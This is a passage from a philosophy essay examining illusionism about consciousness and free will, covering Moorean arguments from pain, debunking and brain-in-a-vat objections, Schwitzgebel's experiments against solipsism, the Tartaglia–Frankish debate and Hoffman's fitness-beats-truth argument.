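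Balog, a physicalist, offers a competing explanation. She thinks that experiences are real brain states and that we think about them by using the states themselves. Concepts from brain science don't work like this, so we can't deduce the smell of lavender from a description of neurons even if the smell is nothing but neurons. On this view, the gap is between two ways of thinking about the same thing. If she is right, illusionists lose one of their main reasons for rejecting consciousness, but they can still ask how a thought that contains a brain state makes that state feel like anything.

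### Moore's hands and Chalmers's argument from pain

In 1939, G. E. Moore claimed to prove that there is an external world by showing people his hands. He held up one hand and then the other, and concluded that two human hands existed at that moment. Loginov (2024), in *Illusionism, Moore, and Chalmers*, restates the proof as follows:

1. There are two hands.
2. If two hands exist, so do some external objects.
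3. So external objects exist.

Moore had already argued that hands are external objects because they don't depend on anyone perceiving them. If I say that there is a soap bubble in front of me, I imply that it could have been there before I noticed it and could still be there when I look away, which is part of how a real bubble differs from a hallucination. Moore thought that a good proof must have premises that differ from its conclusion, that we must know the premises to be true, and that the conclusion must follow from them. He believed his proof met all three conditions. He couldn't prove to a sceptic that he had hands, but he thought he could know it without a proof. He said that suggesting he didn't know it was like suggesting he didn't know he was standing up and talking.

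Chalmers uses the same approach against illusionism:

1. People sometimes feel pain.
2. Nobody would ever feel pain if strong illusionism were true.
3. So strong illusionism is false.

Illusionists could reply that people do feel pain, in the sense that their brains register damage and make them want it to stop. Chalmers thinks they shouldn't say this, because it seems obvious to us that pain has a feel, and illusionists have to explain that claim away. If he were a strong illusionist, he would say that nobody has ever felt pain.

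Chalmers then imagines how the argument would continue. The illusionist accuses the realist of assuming what she was supposed to prove. The realist says it was obvious that people feel pain before anyone had a theory about it. The illusionist agrees, but says illusionism predicts this, since our brains would make us find it obvious even if it were false. The realist answers that her evidence is the pain itself, not that she finds it obvious. The illusionist denies that there is any such evidence. Chalmers admits that the illusionist has the more interesting side of this debate, but as a conscious being he thinks the realist is right.

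The illusionist in this exchange is wrong to claim that the realist's stubbornness confirms her theory, because realists also expect people in pain to find it obvious that they are. Similarly, police learn very little when a suspect insists he is innocent, because they would expect a guilty man to do the same. The fact that people find their pain obvious isn't strong evidence against illusionism either, unless illusionists have trouble explaining it.

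Philosophers disagree about whether the realist may appeal to the pain itself. Strawson admits that, formally speaking, he is begging the question, but says that this is sometimes the correct response. Daniel Stoljar thinks Strawson needn't admit this. Moore learned that he had hands by seeing and feeling them, without first refuting the sceptics. Similarly, I learn that I am in pain by being in pain, without first refuting illusionism. Stoljar's defence seems right for the ordinary remark "I'm in pain", but it is less clear that it covers the claim that pain has a phenomenal feel in the sense that illusionists deny.

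Loginov thinks that Moore's proof succeeds and Chalmers's argument fails because only Moore's premise is part of common sense. If I put a kettle on the stove and go to another room, I assume that it is still there and that the water will boil, so I already believe that things can exist when nobody perceives them. It is much harder to find an everyday belief that commits people to phenomenal properties. When a doctor asks me what my pain feels like, I might say that it is as if something were pricking me from the inside. Illusionists can accept that answer, because it only compares one pain with another. If I insist that there is something more that no comparison captures, I can do little except say "this" emphatically, and ordinary patients don't talk that way. According to Loginov, even philosophy students need time to learn how to use "what it is like" as a technical phrase. But Strawson,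 in *Something Like It*, calls the idea "crystal clear" and complains that people keep twisting it.

Loginov's examples make it doubtful that common sense includes everything philosophers have said about qualia. But Chalmers needs only the claims that pain hurts and that hurting is more than a pattern of causes and reactions. People know the first without studying philosophy, but it is unclear whether they ordinarily believe the second. Most people in Díaz's studies were willing to say that pain just is brain activity unless he told them that the question was controversial.

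### Is pain more certain than the external world?

Some realists think they can be more confident than Moore. In his 2014 blog post *Could Consciousness be an Illusion?*, the philosopher Philip Goff says he is more certain of the pain in his knee than of anything else, including the existence of the external world. So he finds illusionism less plausible than solipsism, the view that nothing exists except one's own mind.

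Goff concedes that we can be wrong about our experiences. Hypochondriacs may persuade themselves that they feel sick, and people sometimes mistake pressure for pain or anxiety for sexual attraction. He then asks whether all our beliefs about our own consciousness could be wrong. He answers that thinking is itself a kind of conscious experience, so even someone who was wrong about all her feelings would be conscious as long as she believed anything. He admits that this view of thought is highly contentious.

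He could have given a simpler answer. If I mistake a crow for a raven, I don't start to doubt that there was a bird. Similarly, a person who mistakes pressure for pain is wrong about which sensation she has, but this gives her very little reason to think that she has none.

In the discussion below the post, Goff said that he no longer thinks our knowledge of our own experience is infallible, and compared it to our knowledge of mathematics. *The Super Justification Argument for Phenomenal Transparency* attributes a similar claim to his later book, that our judgments about our current experiences are about as well justified as simple mathematical judgments and better justified than ordinary perception. This is weaker than infallibility but would be enough for a Moorean argument, just as people can reject a clever proof that 1 equals 2 without claiming that they could never make a mistake in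 arithmetic.

In *How can you be so sure?* (2022), Kammerer argues that realists can't get the certainty they need. According to Loginov's summary, he thinks that Moore's kind of argument works against philosophical theories but not against scientific ones. The Sun and the Moon look the same size, but that is no reason to reject astronomy. Whether two distant events happen at the same time seems to have a single answer, but Einstein showed that it depends on who is measuring. Kammerer thinks that the case for illusionism is partly scientific, so realists need "super-Moorean" certainty, meaning that they must be much more certain of their pains than Moore was of his hands.

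Illusionists can then try to debunk the extra certainty by saying that our brains would make us feel specially certain about pain in any case. A realist might answer that she is specially certain of having this certainty, but the illusionist can try to debunk that too. Kammerer thinks that after a few rounds the realist will be making claims that nobody finds obvious, and will have to rely on a disputed theory of how we know our own minds, such as that we are directly acquainted with our experiences. Since that theory already implies that illusionism is false, she will be begging the question.

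Loginov doubts that the comparison between illusionism and science is justified. Galileo and Einstein made predictions that other scientists later confirmed, whereas the arguments for illusionism mostly concern simplicity, or how odd phenomenal properties would be. Several scientific theories of consciousness also include qualia.

Schwitzgebel objects to the regress itself. In *How to Defeat Higher-Order Regress Arguments for Skepticism* (2022), he compares it with an argument by David Hume. Hume observed that merchants check long sums, so they don't fully trust their own arithmetic, and he argued that we should have at least a tiny doubt about even the simplest addition. He argued that we should also doubt our estimate of our own reliability, and then doubt that doubt, until no confidence remains. Schwitzgebel thinks Hume's and Kammerer's arguments fail for similar reasons.

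He seems to be right that the regress does little to undermine the original belief. A child can know that two and two make four without knowing how she knows it, let alone how she knows that she knows it. Likewise, a man who has burned his hand can know that it hurts even if he has nothing to say in the fourth round of Kammerer's debate. Kammerer's argument is stronger if he means only that the realist's certainty shouldn't persuade an illusionist, who can say that she feels the same certainty and has learned not to trust it.

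### A Moorean argument for free will

We can write a similar argument against Strawson's view of free will:

1. People sometimes deserve blame for what they do.
2. If Strawson is right, nobody ever deserves blame.
3. So Strawson is wrong.

The belief that people sometimes deserve blame can be extremely strong. In the introduction to *An Interview with Galen Strawson*, Sommers asks readers to imagine that a mouse in the wiring, not Timothy McVeigh, had destroyed the federal building in Oklahoma City. The victims' families would have grieved just as much, but they wouldn't have hated the mouse or wanted it punished. Many people are surer that McVeigh deserved blame than of anything a philosopher says about self-creation. If Kammerer is right that Moorean arguments work better against philosophy than against science, a Moorean argument from this belief should work better than Chalmers's, because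 Strawson's argument doesn't rely on any scientific discovery.

It does worse, however, because "deserve blame" can mean different things. McVeigh knew what he was doing and nobody forced him, so it was right to condemn him and lock him up. Strawson can accept this judgment, which is about as certain as any moral judgment. But he denies that it could be fair to make McVeigh suffer even if this did no one any good. Some people are sure that it could be, but many others have doubts when they think about it. Sommers points out that most of us already believe that heredity and environment shape our characters and that we aren't responsible for either. So common sense supplies much of the case against ultimate responsibility.

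Chalmers's argument from pain has a similar ambiguity, because "feel pain" might mean that something hurts or just that the brain registers damage and reacts to it. But if we take away the hurting, we lose what seemed most obvious about pain. In McVeigh's case, we can take away ultimate responsibility and still say everything that was most obvious, including that he meant to kill people and that we should condemn him for it. Compatibilists will add that we can still say he acted freely.

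An argument from the experience of choosing has a different weakness. Suppose I insist that I just know I could have chosen the cake, even if everything before the choice had been exactly the same. But as with the woman and the wallet, a cause I didn't notice would have felt the same as no cause. If seeming to feel something is feeling it, it follows at most that I felt free.

Strawson's students mostly accepted his argument against free will, but Sommers reports that people often call the denial of free will absurd, and even more often "unacceptable". Someone who calls a view unacceptable may mainly dislike what would follow if it were true. Critics of illusionism about consciousness more often say they can't make sense of the idea that it is true.

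### Arguing from consciousness to free will

In *Only what exists can cause*, Giulio Tononi and colleagues start from the same certainty about experience as Strawson but conclude that free will is real. They say that the existence of my experience is immediate, because I don't infer it from anything, and irrefutable, because doubting it would be another experience. I have to infer everything else. Moore started from the existence of his hands, but Tononi and colleagues think I infer that my hands exist as part of the best explanation of why my experiences are so regular.

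Their next steps come from integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how closely a system's parts work together. They define physical existence as the power to affect things and be affected by them. They think every experience must exist for the person having it, be specific, form a single whole, have definite limits, and have a structure. They argue that the physical basis of consciousness must have the same properties. Part of the brain could qualify if it has causal power over itself, as a whole that doesn't reduce to its separate parts.

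Tononi and colleagues argue that only a conscious whole exists absolutely, meaning for itself and not just from someone else's point of view. They conclude that, since only what exists can cause anything, I cause my decisions, and my neurons and atoms do not. Suppose I imagine raising my hand or leaving it down, think of a reason to raise it, decide to do so, and then raise it. Many neuroscientists would say that my neurons caused all of this, so free will in any deep sense is an illusion or an incoherent idea. Tononi and colleagues reply that I really had the alternatives and the reasons, and that I am responsible for what I did.

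Tononi and colleagues start from the certainty that I have an experience, but I may have that certainty and still doubt their conclusion that my neurons exist less fully than I do, or that they cause nothing. They also say that a computer simulating my brain wouldn't genuinely exist or cause anything. But the computer could print out my next decision, and in the ordinary sense it would have caused the words to appear on the paper. So they must mean something special by "cause", and it isn't clear that free will requires being a cause in that sense.

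Even if I cause my actions in the sense Tononi and colleagues describe, Strawson can still ask where I got the values I acted on. They say that free decisions can change who we become and so make us progressively more responsible, but Strawson's regress applies to those decisions too. He shares Tononi's certainty about experience, but it gives him no reason to think that anyone has chosen the character they started with.

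## Whether the same argument removes the external world

Moore was more certain that he had hands than he was of any argument that he didn't, and Chalmers takes the same view of his pain. A critic of illusionism can also attack the form of the reasoning, without appealing to certainty. If an argument against consciousness or free will would also show that there are no tables, it proves too much, and we can reject it even before we find the faulty step.

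Critics can make this charge in at least three ways. One uses a brain that scientists keep alive in a vat and feed with signals from a computer. Suppose a woman believes there is a table in front of her. A neuroscientist could explain her belief by describing only what happens in her brain, and a brain in a vat could go through the same states with no table nearby. According to the debunking argument, our beliefs about consciousness aren't justified if they have an explanation that is independent of consciousness. The woman's belief seems to have an explanation that is independent of tables, so by the same reasoning it isn't justified either.

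Illusionists reject phenomenal properties largely because these don't fit into the physical world as scientists describe it. But people learned about that world by looking, listening and touching. Tartaglia's version of the charge, in *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, is that if experience is an illusion, we lose our reason to trust physics, and with it our reason to be illusionists.

A critic can also start from Yudkowsky's advice to ask "Why do I think I have free will?" *Righting a Wrong Question* itself lists "Why do I think reality exists?" as a question of the same kind. If answering the first question can show that free will is an illusion, perhaps answering the second can show that reality is an illusion too.

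### Four ways to be independent of a table

Chalmers points out that "independent" can mean several things, and his distinctions answer much of the vat objection. An explanation of a belief can be independent of a thing in four senses:

- Descriptive: the explanation doesn't mention the thing.
- Modal: everything in the explanation could have been there without the thing.
- Causal: the thing plays no causal role in the processes that the explanation describes.
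- Constitutive: the thing doesn't consist of anything in the explanation, and nothing in the explanation consists of it.

The neuroscientist's account of the woman at breakfast starts with signals from her eyes and ends with the words "There's a table". Apart from those words, it never mentions a table, so it is descriptively independent of tables. A computer could have sent the same signals, so the account is modally independent of tables too. But it isn't causally independent, because in her case the signals came from light that had bounced off a table. The account leaves out the table only because it starts after the light reached her eyes. Similarly, someone can explain a letter on the mat by saying that the postman pushed it through the door. That explanation leaves out the friend who wrote the letter, but nobody would conclude that there was no friend.

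A physicist could begin the account earlier, with the particles that the light bounced off. This account needn't mention tables either, but those particles make up the table, so it isn't constitutively independent of tables.

Chalmers suggests that a debunking argument needs something like causal and constitutive independence together. The woman's belief has neither, so the argument doesn't apply to it. The desert traveller's belief in a lake has all four kinds of independence from lakes, because light from the sky causes it and the sky is not a lake. Even this shows only that what the traveller sees gives her no reason to believe in a lake, since there could be a real one behind the next dune.

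The vat objection refutes some careless arguments against consciousness. A neuroscientist may one day explain everything people say about their experiences without using the word "experience", and perhaps a zombie could say the same things. Neither point is enough to debunk belief in consciousness, because both have parallels for tables. A neuroscientist might also explain everything people say about tables without using the word "table", and perhaps a brain in a vat could say the same things even if there were no tables.

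Zombies still seem more worrying than vats, I think because a vat needs a substitute for the table. If we take the table out of the kitchen, light stops arriving from it, so the scientists have to add a computer to reproduce the table's effects. If zombies are possible, we can take away experience and put nothing in its place. Chalmers makes a related point when he asks whether our intuitions about consciousness are correct only by coincidence. He says that the mere possibility of believing in tables without tables needn't make true beliefs about tables a coincidence. With consciousness, he thinks, the structure of our thinking seems to explain our intuitions almost completely, so the experience can look unnecessary. A physicalist who thinks that pain is a brain state won't share this worry, because for her, taking away the pain means taking away the brain state, and then the person would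 stop complaining.

### The same test for free will and consciousness

In the table below, "yes" means that a full explanation of the belief can be independent, in that sense, of what the belief is about.

| Belief | Descriptive | Modal | Causal | Constitutive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a table here | yes | yes | no | no |
| There is a lake ahead (in a mirage) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| What I do depends on my deliberation | yes | yes | no | no |
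| Nothing beforehand settles what I will choose | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| My pain has a phenomenal feel | yes | disputed | disputed | disputed |

The belief that our actions depend on our deliberation survives the argument as well as the belief in tables does. Someone paralysed in her sleep could wake up still believing that she would get out of bed if she decided to, so people can hold the belief when it is false. But they ordinarily hold it because they have often thought something over and then done what they decided. If Wegner were right that conscious thoughts never produce our actions, the part of this belief about conscious thought would be more like the mirage, but his experiments don't show that he is right.

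The belief that nothing beforehand settles our choices is as poorly supported as the belief in the lake. A brain still comparing its options would give us the impression that the outcome was open whether or not earlier causes had settled it. Kane could still be right that some choices are undetermined, just as there could be a lake behind the dune, but he needs evidence other than this impression.

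Galen Strawson's argument against free will doesn't depend on where beliefs come from, so the vat objection doesn't apply to it. His argument also seems hard to apply to tables. Strawson says that people would have to create their own characters to be ultimately responsible, but nobody thinks that a table must have made itself to hold up a plate.

The answers about pain depend on one's theory of consciousness. If the brain produces experiences that never influence it, they don't cause our beliefs about them, though Chalmers would add that they may still be part of those beliefs. If pain is a brain state that makes us complain, it is in the same position as the table. The causal answer is also "no" on Chalmers's preferred view, on which experience helps cause what we say about it.

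A debunking argument succeeds only where nothing that causes or constitutes the belief fits the concept. Finding a cause isn't enough to save the belief, since an illusionist agrees that something in the brain causes our belief in phenomenal consciousness. Frankish says that it is a complicated physical state that we misrepresent as a simple feel. When a traveller mistakes a mirage for a lake, the sky causes the belief, but it doesn't fit the concept of a lake, because nobody could drink from it or swim in it. The thing in the kitchen that causes our belief in a table holds up plates and bruises shins, so it does fit the concept, whatever physicists discover about its insides.

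This makes the debunking argument less useful to illusionists than it first appears. Chalmers calls debunking arguments the best arguments for illusionism. But before such an argument can work, illusionists have to show that the brain states behind our beliefs don't fit the concept of a feel. Chalmers would grant them much of this, because he thinks our ordinary concept of pain isn't a concept of what a state does. Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Inflate and Explode*, objects that illusionists and eliminativists usually reach their conclusion by building a dubious property into consciousness, such as being impossible to doubt. If he is right, their reasoning is like denying that tables exist because nothing is perfectly solid.

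Realists about consciousness also have a defence that realists about tables lack. Chalmers thinks that direct acquaintance justifies our beliefs about experience, whatever caused them, and *The paradox of phenomenal judgement and the case against illusionism* also appeals to acquaintance. The woman at breakfast can't defend her belief in the table this way. If the table had no effect on her, she would be right about it only by luck.

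### Tables as the best explanation

So far I have assumed that light from a table reached the woman's eyes. A sceptic will say that she can't check this, since a brain in a vat would be equally sure of it. Moore would answer that she knows she has a table. *Illusionism, Moore, and Chalmers* reports that Chalmers borrowed the form of Moore's proof for his argument from pain, but argued in 2022 that the original proof was wrong.

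Many philosophers say that external things are part of the best explanation of what we perceive. In 1912, Bertrand Russell gave the example of a cat that gets hungry between one sighting and the next. If the cat were only the patches of colour that Russell sees, its hunger would be strange, because patches of colour don't get hungry. He concluded that believing in a real cat makes better sense of his experience, although he couldn't prove that life wasn't a dream.

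In *Experimental Evidence for the Existence of an External World* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel and his graduate student Alan Moore like this approach but find Russell's version too quick. A world that contains billions of people and far more objects is not obviously simpler than a single mind, and people can dream about hungry cats. So Schwitzgebel and Moore tried to test radical solipsism, the view that nothing exists except one's own stream of conscious experience. Schwitzgebel was the subject. He allowed himself to trust his introspection, his memory of events since the experiments began, and ordinary scientific reasoning. He didn't assume that anything had existed the day before, or that Moore was real.

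He willed himself to draw the queen of clubs from a pack of cards and drew the ten of diamonds. This lack of control wasn't enough to refute solipsism, because when he closes his eyes he sees shifting colours that he can't control either, and a solipsist could say that everything is like that. He therefore looked for signs of something that could reason or remember better than he could.

In the first experiment, Schwitzgebel took about two seconds to guess whether each of 20 four-digit numbers was prime, then had a spreadsheet label them. Afterwards he worked out the answers by hand. He had guessed 11 of the 20 correctly, and the spreadsheet had got 19 right. With Roman numerals he got 13 right and the spreadsheet again got 19. A solipsist would have to say that the look of a number on the screen produces the word "prime" without anything calculating. But 1867, which is prime, looks no more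 like the prime 3023 than like 1387, which isn't prime. The only thing the primes have in common is a mathematical fact that Schwitzgebel hadn't yet worked out.

The second experiment tested Schwitzgebel's memory. Alan read out 20 three-digit numbers, of which Schwitzgebel could recall 7, and later showed him what Alan said was the same list. Alan then told him that the digits came from the decimal expansion of 1 divided by 2012, and Schwitzgebel confirmed by hand that the whole list fitted this rule. They repeated the test with 20 groups of three letters, taken from a speech by Martin Luther King with every other letter left out, and Schwitzgebel recalled 8 of them. He estimated the chance of finding some other simple rule that produced so many of the items he remembered at about one in a million. So the list he saw must have been the one he had heard, and something other than his conscious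 mind had kept the items he forgot.

In the third experiment, Schwitzgebel and Alan played 20 games of speed chess. Schwitzgebel lost 17 and drew one, although he says he tried hard to win. He doubts that he dreamed the games, because he thinks that dreams are vague about the actual moves and that he couldn't have invented moves whose strength he understood only after they had beaten him. Even if an unconscious part of his mind chose the moves, something exists besides his stream of experience.

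I find the experiments convincing against radical solipsism, but they don't show that tables exist. Schwitzgebel and Moore say that the external world could be material, divine, an evil demon or some strange computer, as long as it can support intelligence. For example, a brain in a vat could lose at chess to the computer that feeds it signals.

To argue against the vat, we need a different argument, based on which explanation is best. Jonathan Vogel points out that being spherical explains why a thing behaves like a sphere, whereas we need a longer explanation if something that isn't a sphere behaves like one. The computer that runs the vat would similarly have to keep track of how high the table is, what is on it and what happens when someone leans on one corner. The sceptic's story then needs everything in the ordinary story, plus a computer and some scientists. This makes the vat less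 likely but doesn't exclude it. Schwitzgebel, in *The Weirdness of the World*, thinks it is reasonable not to dismiss sceptical possibilities entirely, including the possibility that only one's own mind exists.

This defence of tables doesn't carry over to undetermined choices. Tables explain why the woman's plate stays up, why she has a bruise on her shin and why her guests all sit around the same place. Undetermined choices don't seem to explain anything better than determined ones would. Control in the compatibilist's sense does explain things, such as why people buy fewer cigarettes when the price goes up.

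A realist about consciousness has a harder decision. If brain processes can explain everything that people do and say, then feels aren't needed to explain any of it, and she can't defend them as Russell defended his cat. Most realists would answer that experiences are the evidence, and that cats and tables are the hypotheses that explain it. Schwitzgebel makes the same assumption in his experiments, taking his stream of experience for granted and testing whether anything else exists. But an illusionist could accept his results too, because they consist of guesses, words on a screen, remembered numbers and chess moves, and the score would be the same whether or not any of it had a phenomenal feel.

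### Two other uses of the vat

Some idealists argue that if a brain in a vat could have all our experiences while being wrong about everything around it, then our experiences can't justify our beliefs about the physical world. They think our experiences obviously do justify those beliefs, so they conclude that the physical world must depend on experience. In *Idealism and Illusions*, Smithson defends the view that facts about things like tables depend on the experiences people have and on those they would have in other conditions. On this view, for there to be a cup on the table is roughly for people to see a cup when they look and feel one when they reach out.

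Critics of idealism object that experience and reality can't be so closely connected, because a straight stick looks bent in water. Smithson replies that ordinary people can tell the stick is straight from further experiences, such as touching it, and that idealists can use the same evidence. This is a good reply to the objection, but illusionists can't use idealism to defend the existence of tables against the brain-in-a-vat argument, because they deny that there are any phenomenal experiences for the facts about tables to depend on.

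The vat also appears in an argument against illusionism. *If Simulation Hypothesis is Possible, Illusionism is False* tells the story of Grace, a scientist who finds strong evidence for illusionism. Unknown to her, she lives in a computer simulation, and her experiences come from a brain in a vat outside it. The illusionist explanation is true of everyone else in her world but not of her. The paper argues that illusionists are wrong because we can't be sure we aren't in a simulation.

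This doesn't follow, because a theory can be right even if we can't rule out that it is wrong. The argument itself proves too much, because the same reasoning would refute geology. We can't be sure that we aren't in a simulation where a computer program, rather than the movement of rock, causes earthquakes. The argument also leaves most of illusionism intact, because it assumes that the outside brain misrepresents its own states, just as illusionists say brains do. On that assumption, Grace is wrong about where the illusion arises but may be right about its nature.

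### The evidence for physics

James Tartaglia agrees with Frankish that if everything is physical, phenomenal consciousness must be an illusion. But he rejects the claim that everything is physical, partly because he thinks illusionists who accept it undermine their own evidence.

Tartaglia imagines someone who closes her eyes and seems to see a vivid red patch. Frankish would say that she is only inclined to judge that there is such a patch, and that nothing like it exists in her brain or anywhere else. Tartaglia concludes that her judgment has a cause but no evidence behind it, so she is rather like someone with an uncontrollable urge to utter certain sentences.

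He then argues that people arrived at physics by drawing conclusions about the world from their experiences. If our judgments about our experiences are completely unreliable, we should have much less confidence in physics. He compares this to Egyptologists finding out that a book they had relied on for a thousand years was worthless. Since illusionists depend on physics to show that experience is an illusion, they should have less confidence in illusionism too.

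An illusionist might reply that experience gets some things right, such as the shape of an apple, and is wrong only about qualitative feels. Tartaglia objects that the shape we notice in experience is the shape of the illusory patch, so we can't assume that it matches the apple's. We could pick out the accurate parts of experience only if we already knew from physics which they were.

Frankish answers that illusionists don't think experience is wholly illusory. Someone who judges that she sees a red postbox can be right, if "red" refers to how surfaces reflect light. She is wrong only if she adds that her experience has a reddish feel. Our senses evolved to track such surfaces, and Frankish thinks scientists find out which parts of experience to trust through ordinary research.

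This seems right to me, and the history of temperature shows how it can happen. People first told hot from cold by touch, and they would hardly have trusted a thermometer that gave a low reading for boiling water. Once they had good thermometers, they could show that touch is often wrong. A metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one in the same drawer, but a thermometer gives the same reading for both. Touch supplied some of the evidence for trusting thermometers, which were later used to correct it, and nobody thinks this makes thermometers untrustworthy. Frankish makes the general point that giving up some of the beliefs we started with is a problem only if we think all knowledge rests on a foundation that later discoveries can't overturn.

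Tartaglia's comparison with Egyptology would suit illusionism better if the book contained an accurate list of kings, which matched inscriptions on tombs, and a preface claiming that a god dictated it. Egyptologists who stopped believing the preface could still use the list. Similarly, illusionists think that introspection is wrong about what experience is, but that the senses are mostly right about apples and postboxes.

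Frankish also argues that a radically mistaken representation can be useful. Gregory's object looks from one angle like a triangle that couldn't exist. The best way to pick out such objects would be to check whether they produced the illusion. Our concepts of feels might similarly help us track complicated physical properties that we would struggle to recognise in any other way.

Tartaglia anticipates part of this reply. He knows that Frankish accepts experience in a functional sense, as states that register things and guide what we do and say. But he thinks we are aware of our experiences, and so can reason from them, only because of the aspects that realists call phenomenal. If so, functional experience alone can't serve as evidence.

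I don't think he shows this. An astronomer who records a star's position needs her record to depend on where the star was, and it helps if other astronomers get the same result. A camera can meet both conditions. If Chalmers's zombies are possible, they could build the same telescopes, collect the same readings and arrive at the same physics. A realist can insist that zombies would have no evidence and would only be caused to talk as if they did. But then she needs an argument that evidence requires phenomenal experience, and she can't just point out that physicists use their eyes.

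Tartaglia's objection succeeds against the stronger claim that all experience is an illusion, including what it tells us about dials and postboxes. Anyone who accepted that claim would have no evidence left for physics. Illusionists therefore have to say which parts of experience are reliable and how we can know this. Evolution alone is not a full answer because, as Tartaglia notes, natural selection favours survival, not truth. The psychologist Donald Hoffman has used that observation to argue against the external world.

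Tartaglia also fears that illusionism will spread to other subjects. We experience the present moment as special, but modern physics suggests to many people that all times are equally real. If we can't appeal to experience against physics, he thinks, we may have to give up our ordinary ideas of time and perhaps of freedom. Frankish isn't sure that this follows, but he wouldn't mind if it did. He says we can go on living by the illusions that matter to us.

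Tartaglia's own solution starts from dreams. A dreamer who wonders how her brain produces her experiences will think of her dreamed brain, but the brain producing them is the one in her sleeping body. He suggests that our experiences likewise belong to a reality beyond the world of space and time that science describes. He admits that we can say almost nothing about this reality except that it exists. Frankish replies that we therefore can't learn anything more about consciousness from it, and I agree.

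### "Why do I think reality exists?"

Yudkowsky's socks example shows that explaining a belief doesn't refute it. Being able to ask "Why do I think reality exists?" therefore gives us no reason to doubt that it does. But a person who says "You only believe in free will because of how your brain works" has to admit that we believe in tables for the same reason.

The question about reality has two meanings. The first is "Why do I think that anything exists at all?" No answer could explain this belief away, because the belief itself exists. One reader of *Righting a Wrong Question* asked himself why he thought there was something instead of nothing. He answered that he thought he was experiencing something, and when he asked why he thought that, he could only say that he was experiencing something. He added that free will at least felt like a problem one could solve.

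The reader moved quickly from the existence of something to the existence of an experience. Yudkowsky's question guarantees that there is a belief, but not that there is anything it is like to have it. If Goff is right that thinking is itself a kind of conscious experience, then consciousness is as safe from the question as existence is. Illusionists reject Goff's claim, since they think a belief can consist entirely of what a brain state does.

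The question could also mean "Why do I think there is a world outside my mind?" Someone who traces the causes of that belief will soon mention light, tables and other people. Another reader pointed out that this looks circular, because we trust our eyes on the basis of physics and trust physics on the basis of what we have seen. The reader's own reply was that this reasoning has worked so far. It could also have undermined itself. If physicists had concluded that light can't carry information about distant objects, we would have had reason to doubt our eyes, but they concluded that it can. The impression that our choices are undetermined has less support, because the best accounts we have of how people choose explain it without supposing that it is true.

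The blog post *Why I am not (yet) an illusionist* illustrates that explaining why people hold a belief counts against the belief only if there is also evidence that it is false. Its author types a nonsense word mid-sentence and asks whether that wasn't an uncaused choice, but thinks libertarian free will is an illusion, for two reasons. Brain science provides strong evidence that physical causes determine what we do, and it is easy to imagine how a deterministic brain would come to feel free. The evidence for determinism may be weaker than the post suggests, because on many interpretations quantum mechanics gives only the probabilities of what particles will do. But Pereboom has an argument for that case too, which is that free choices would have to match those probabilities by a wild coincidence.

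We have only half of such an argument against tables. We can easily imagine how a brain in a vat would come to believe in them, but we have no evidence that we are brains in vats. The case against consciousness is less complete than the case against undetermined choices, and the post's author is not yet an illusionist about consciousness. Illusionists claim to have independent evidence against phenomenal properties, which is that they would be unlike anything else in science. But illusionists have only sketches of how a brain could produce the illusion, whereas the vat story is easy to understand.

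## Hoffman and Carnap, who applied such arguments to the external world

If an argument would also rule out the external world, that is no objection for someone willing to accept that conclusion. Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, comes close to accepting it. He thinks that tables, and the space they seem to stand in, are constructions of our senses that help us survive. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap argued in 1928 that the claim that the external world is real and the claim that it isn't both lack content.

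### Perception as an interface

Hoffman, Singh and Prakash argue in *The interface theory of perception* that natural selection, which rewards survival and breeding, usually favors useful perceptions over accurate ones. Most vision scientists assume instead that selection made perception largely accurate, since an animal that mistakes a predator for prey is unlikely to live long. Hoffman compares perception to a computer desktop. Two files in the same folder on the screen may be stored in different places on the disk, but the folder still helps the user. Dennett made the same comparison to explain how a brain might represent its own states, and Hoffman applies it to everything we see and touch.

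In Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014), Hoffman writes that we must take our perceptions seriously but not literally. He doesn't recommend ignoring snakes, for example. Similarly, someone who drags the wrong folder to the bin can lose a month's work, although there is no folder inside the computer.

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, explain the idea with a frog that lays its eggs in brackish pools, where they die if the water is too fresh or too salty. Suppose there are eleven levels of salt, with payoffs taken from an example in the same paper, and frogs see every pool as either red or green. One frog's colours depend on the amount of salt, and another's depend on the payoff.

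| Salt level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff for laying eggs | 0 | 2 | 10 | 15 | 19 | 20 | 19 | 15 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Quantity frog sees | red | red | red | red | red | red | green | green | green | green | green |
| Payoff frog sees | red | red | red | green | green | green | green | green | red | red | red |

For the quantity frog, red pools are worth 11 on average and green pools 9.2, so it prefers red. For the payoff frog, green pools are worth 17.6 and red pools 4, so it prefers green. Each frog then chooses between two pools with different salt levels. It takes the one in its preferred colour, or picks at random if both look the same. Over all 55 possible pairs, the quantity frog averages 10.7 and the payoff frog 13.9. If frogs leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs and the two kinds start out equally common,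 there will be about 14 payoff frogs for every quantity frog after ten generations. The quantity frog would still do worse than the payoff frog if its boundary were moved, because no single cut-off averages more than about 12.0.

The payoff frog can't tell the freshest pool from the saltiest, but its colours accurately show which pools suit eggs. It also wins only because each frog sees just two colours. A frog that saw all eleven salt levels and knew the payoffs would average 14.9 and beat both two-colour frogs.

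### The fitness-beats-truth theorem

Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, including Hoffman, try to prove in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* that this kind of result is general. They compare two animals with the same senses. Both know how likely each state of the world is, given what they sense, and what each state is worth to them. The "Truth" animal works out the most probable state behind each sensation and chooses the sensation whose state is worth most. The "Fitness-only" animal averages the payoffs of all the possible states behind each sensation, weighted by their probabilities, and chooses the sensation with the highest average.

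In their example there are three foods, worth 20, 4 and 3, and two sensations, which we can call a sweet smell and a sour smell. The sweet smell comes from the three foods with probabilities 1/13, 9/13 and 3/13, and the sour smell with probabilities 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. The Truth animal concludes that sweet means the food worth 4 and sour means the food worth 3, so it chooses sweet and gets 5 on average. The Fitness-only animal takes into account that a sour smell has a one in five chance of coming from the best food, so it chooses sour and gets 6.6 on average.

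The Fitness-only animal chooses by expected payoff, so its first choice can never have a lower expected payoff than the Truth animal's. The Truth animal can do as well only when both prefer the same option. Prakash and colleagues estimate how often that happens over all possible payoffs and probabilities. They conclude that if an animal can have n different sensations, Fitness-only strictly beats Truth with a probability of at least (n − 3)/(n − 1), which is a third for four sensations and 98% for 101.

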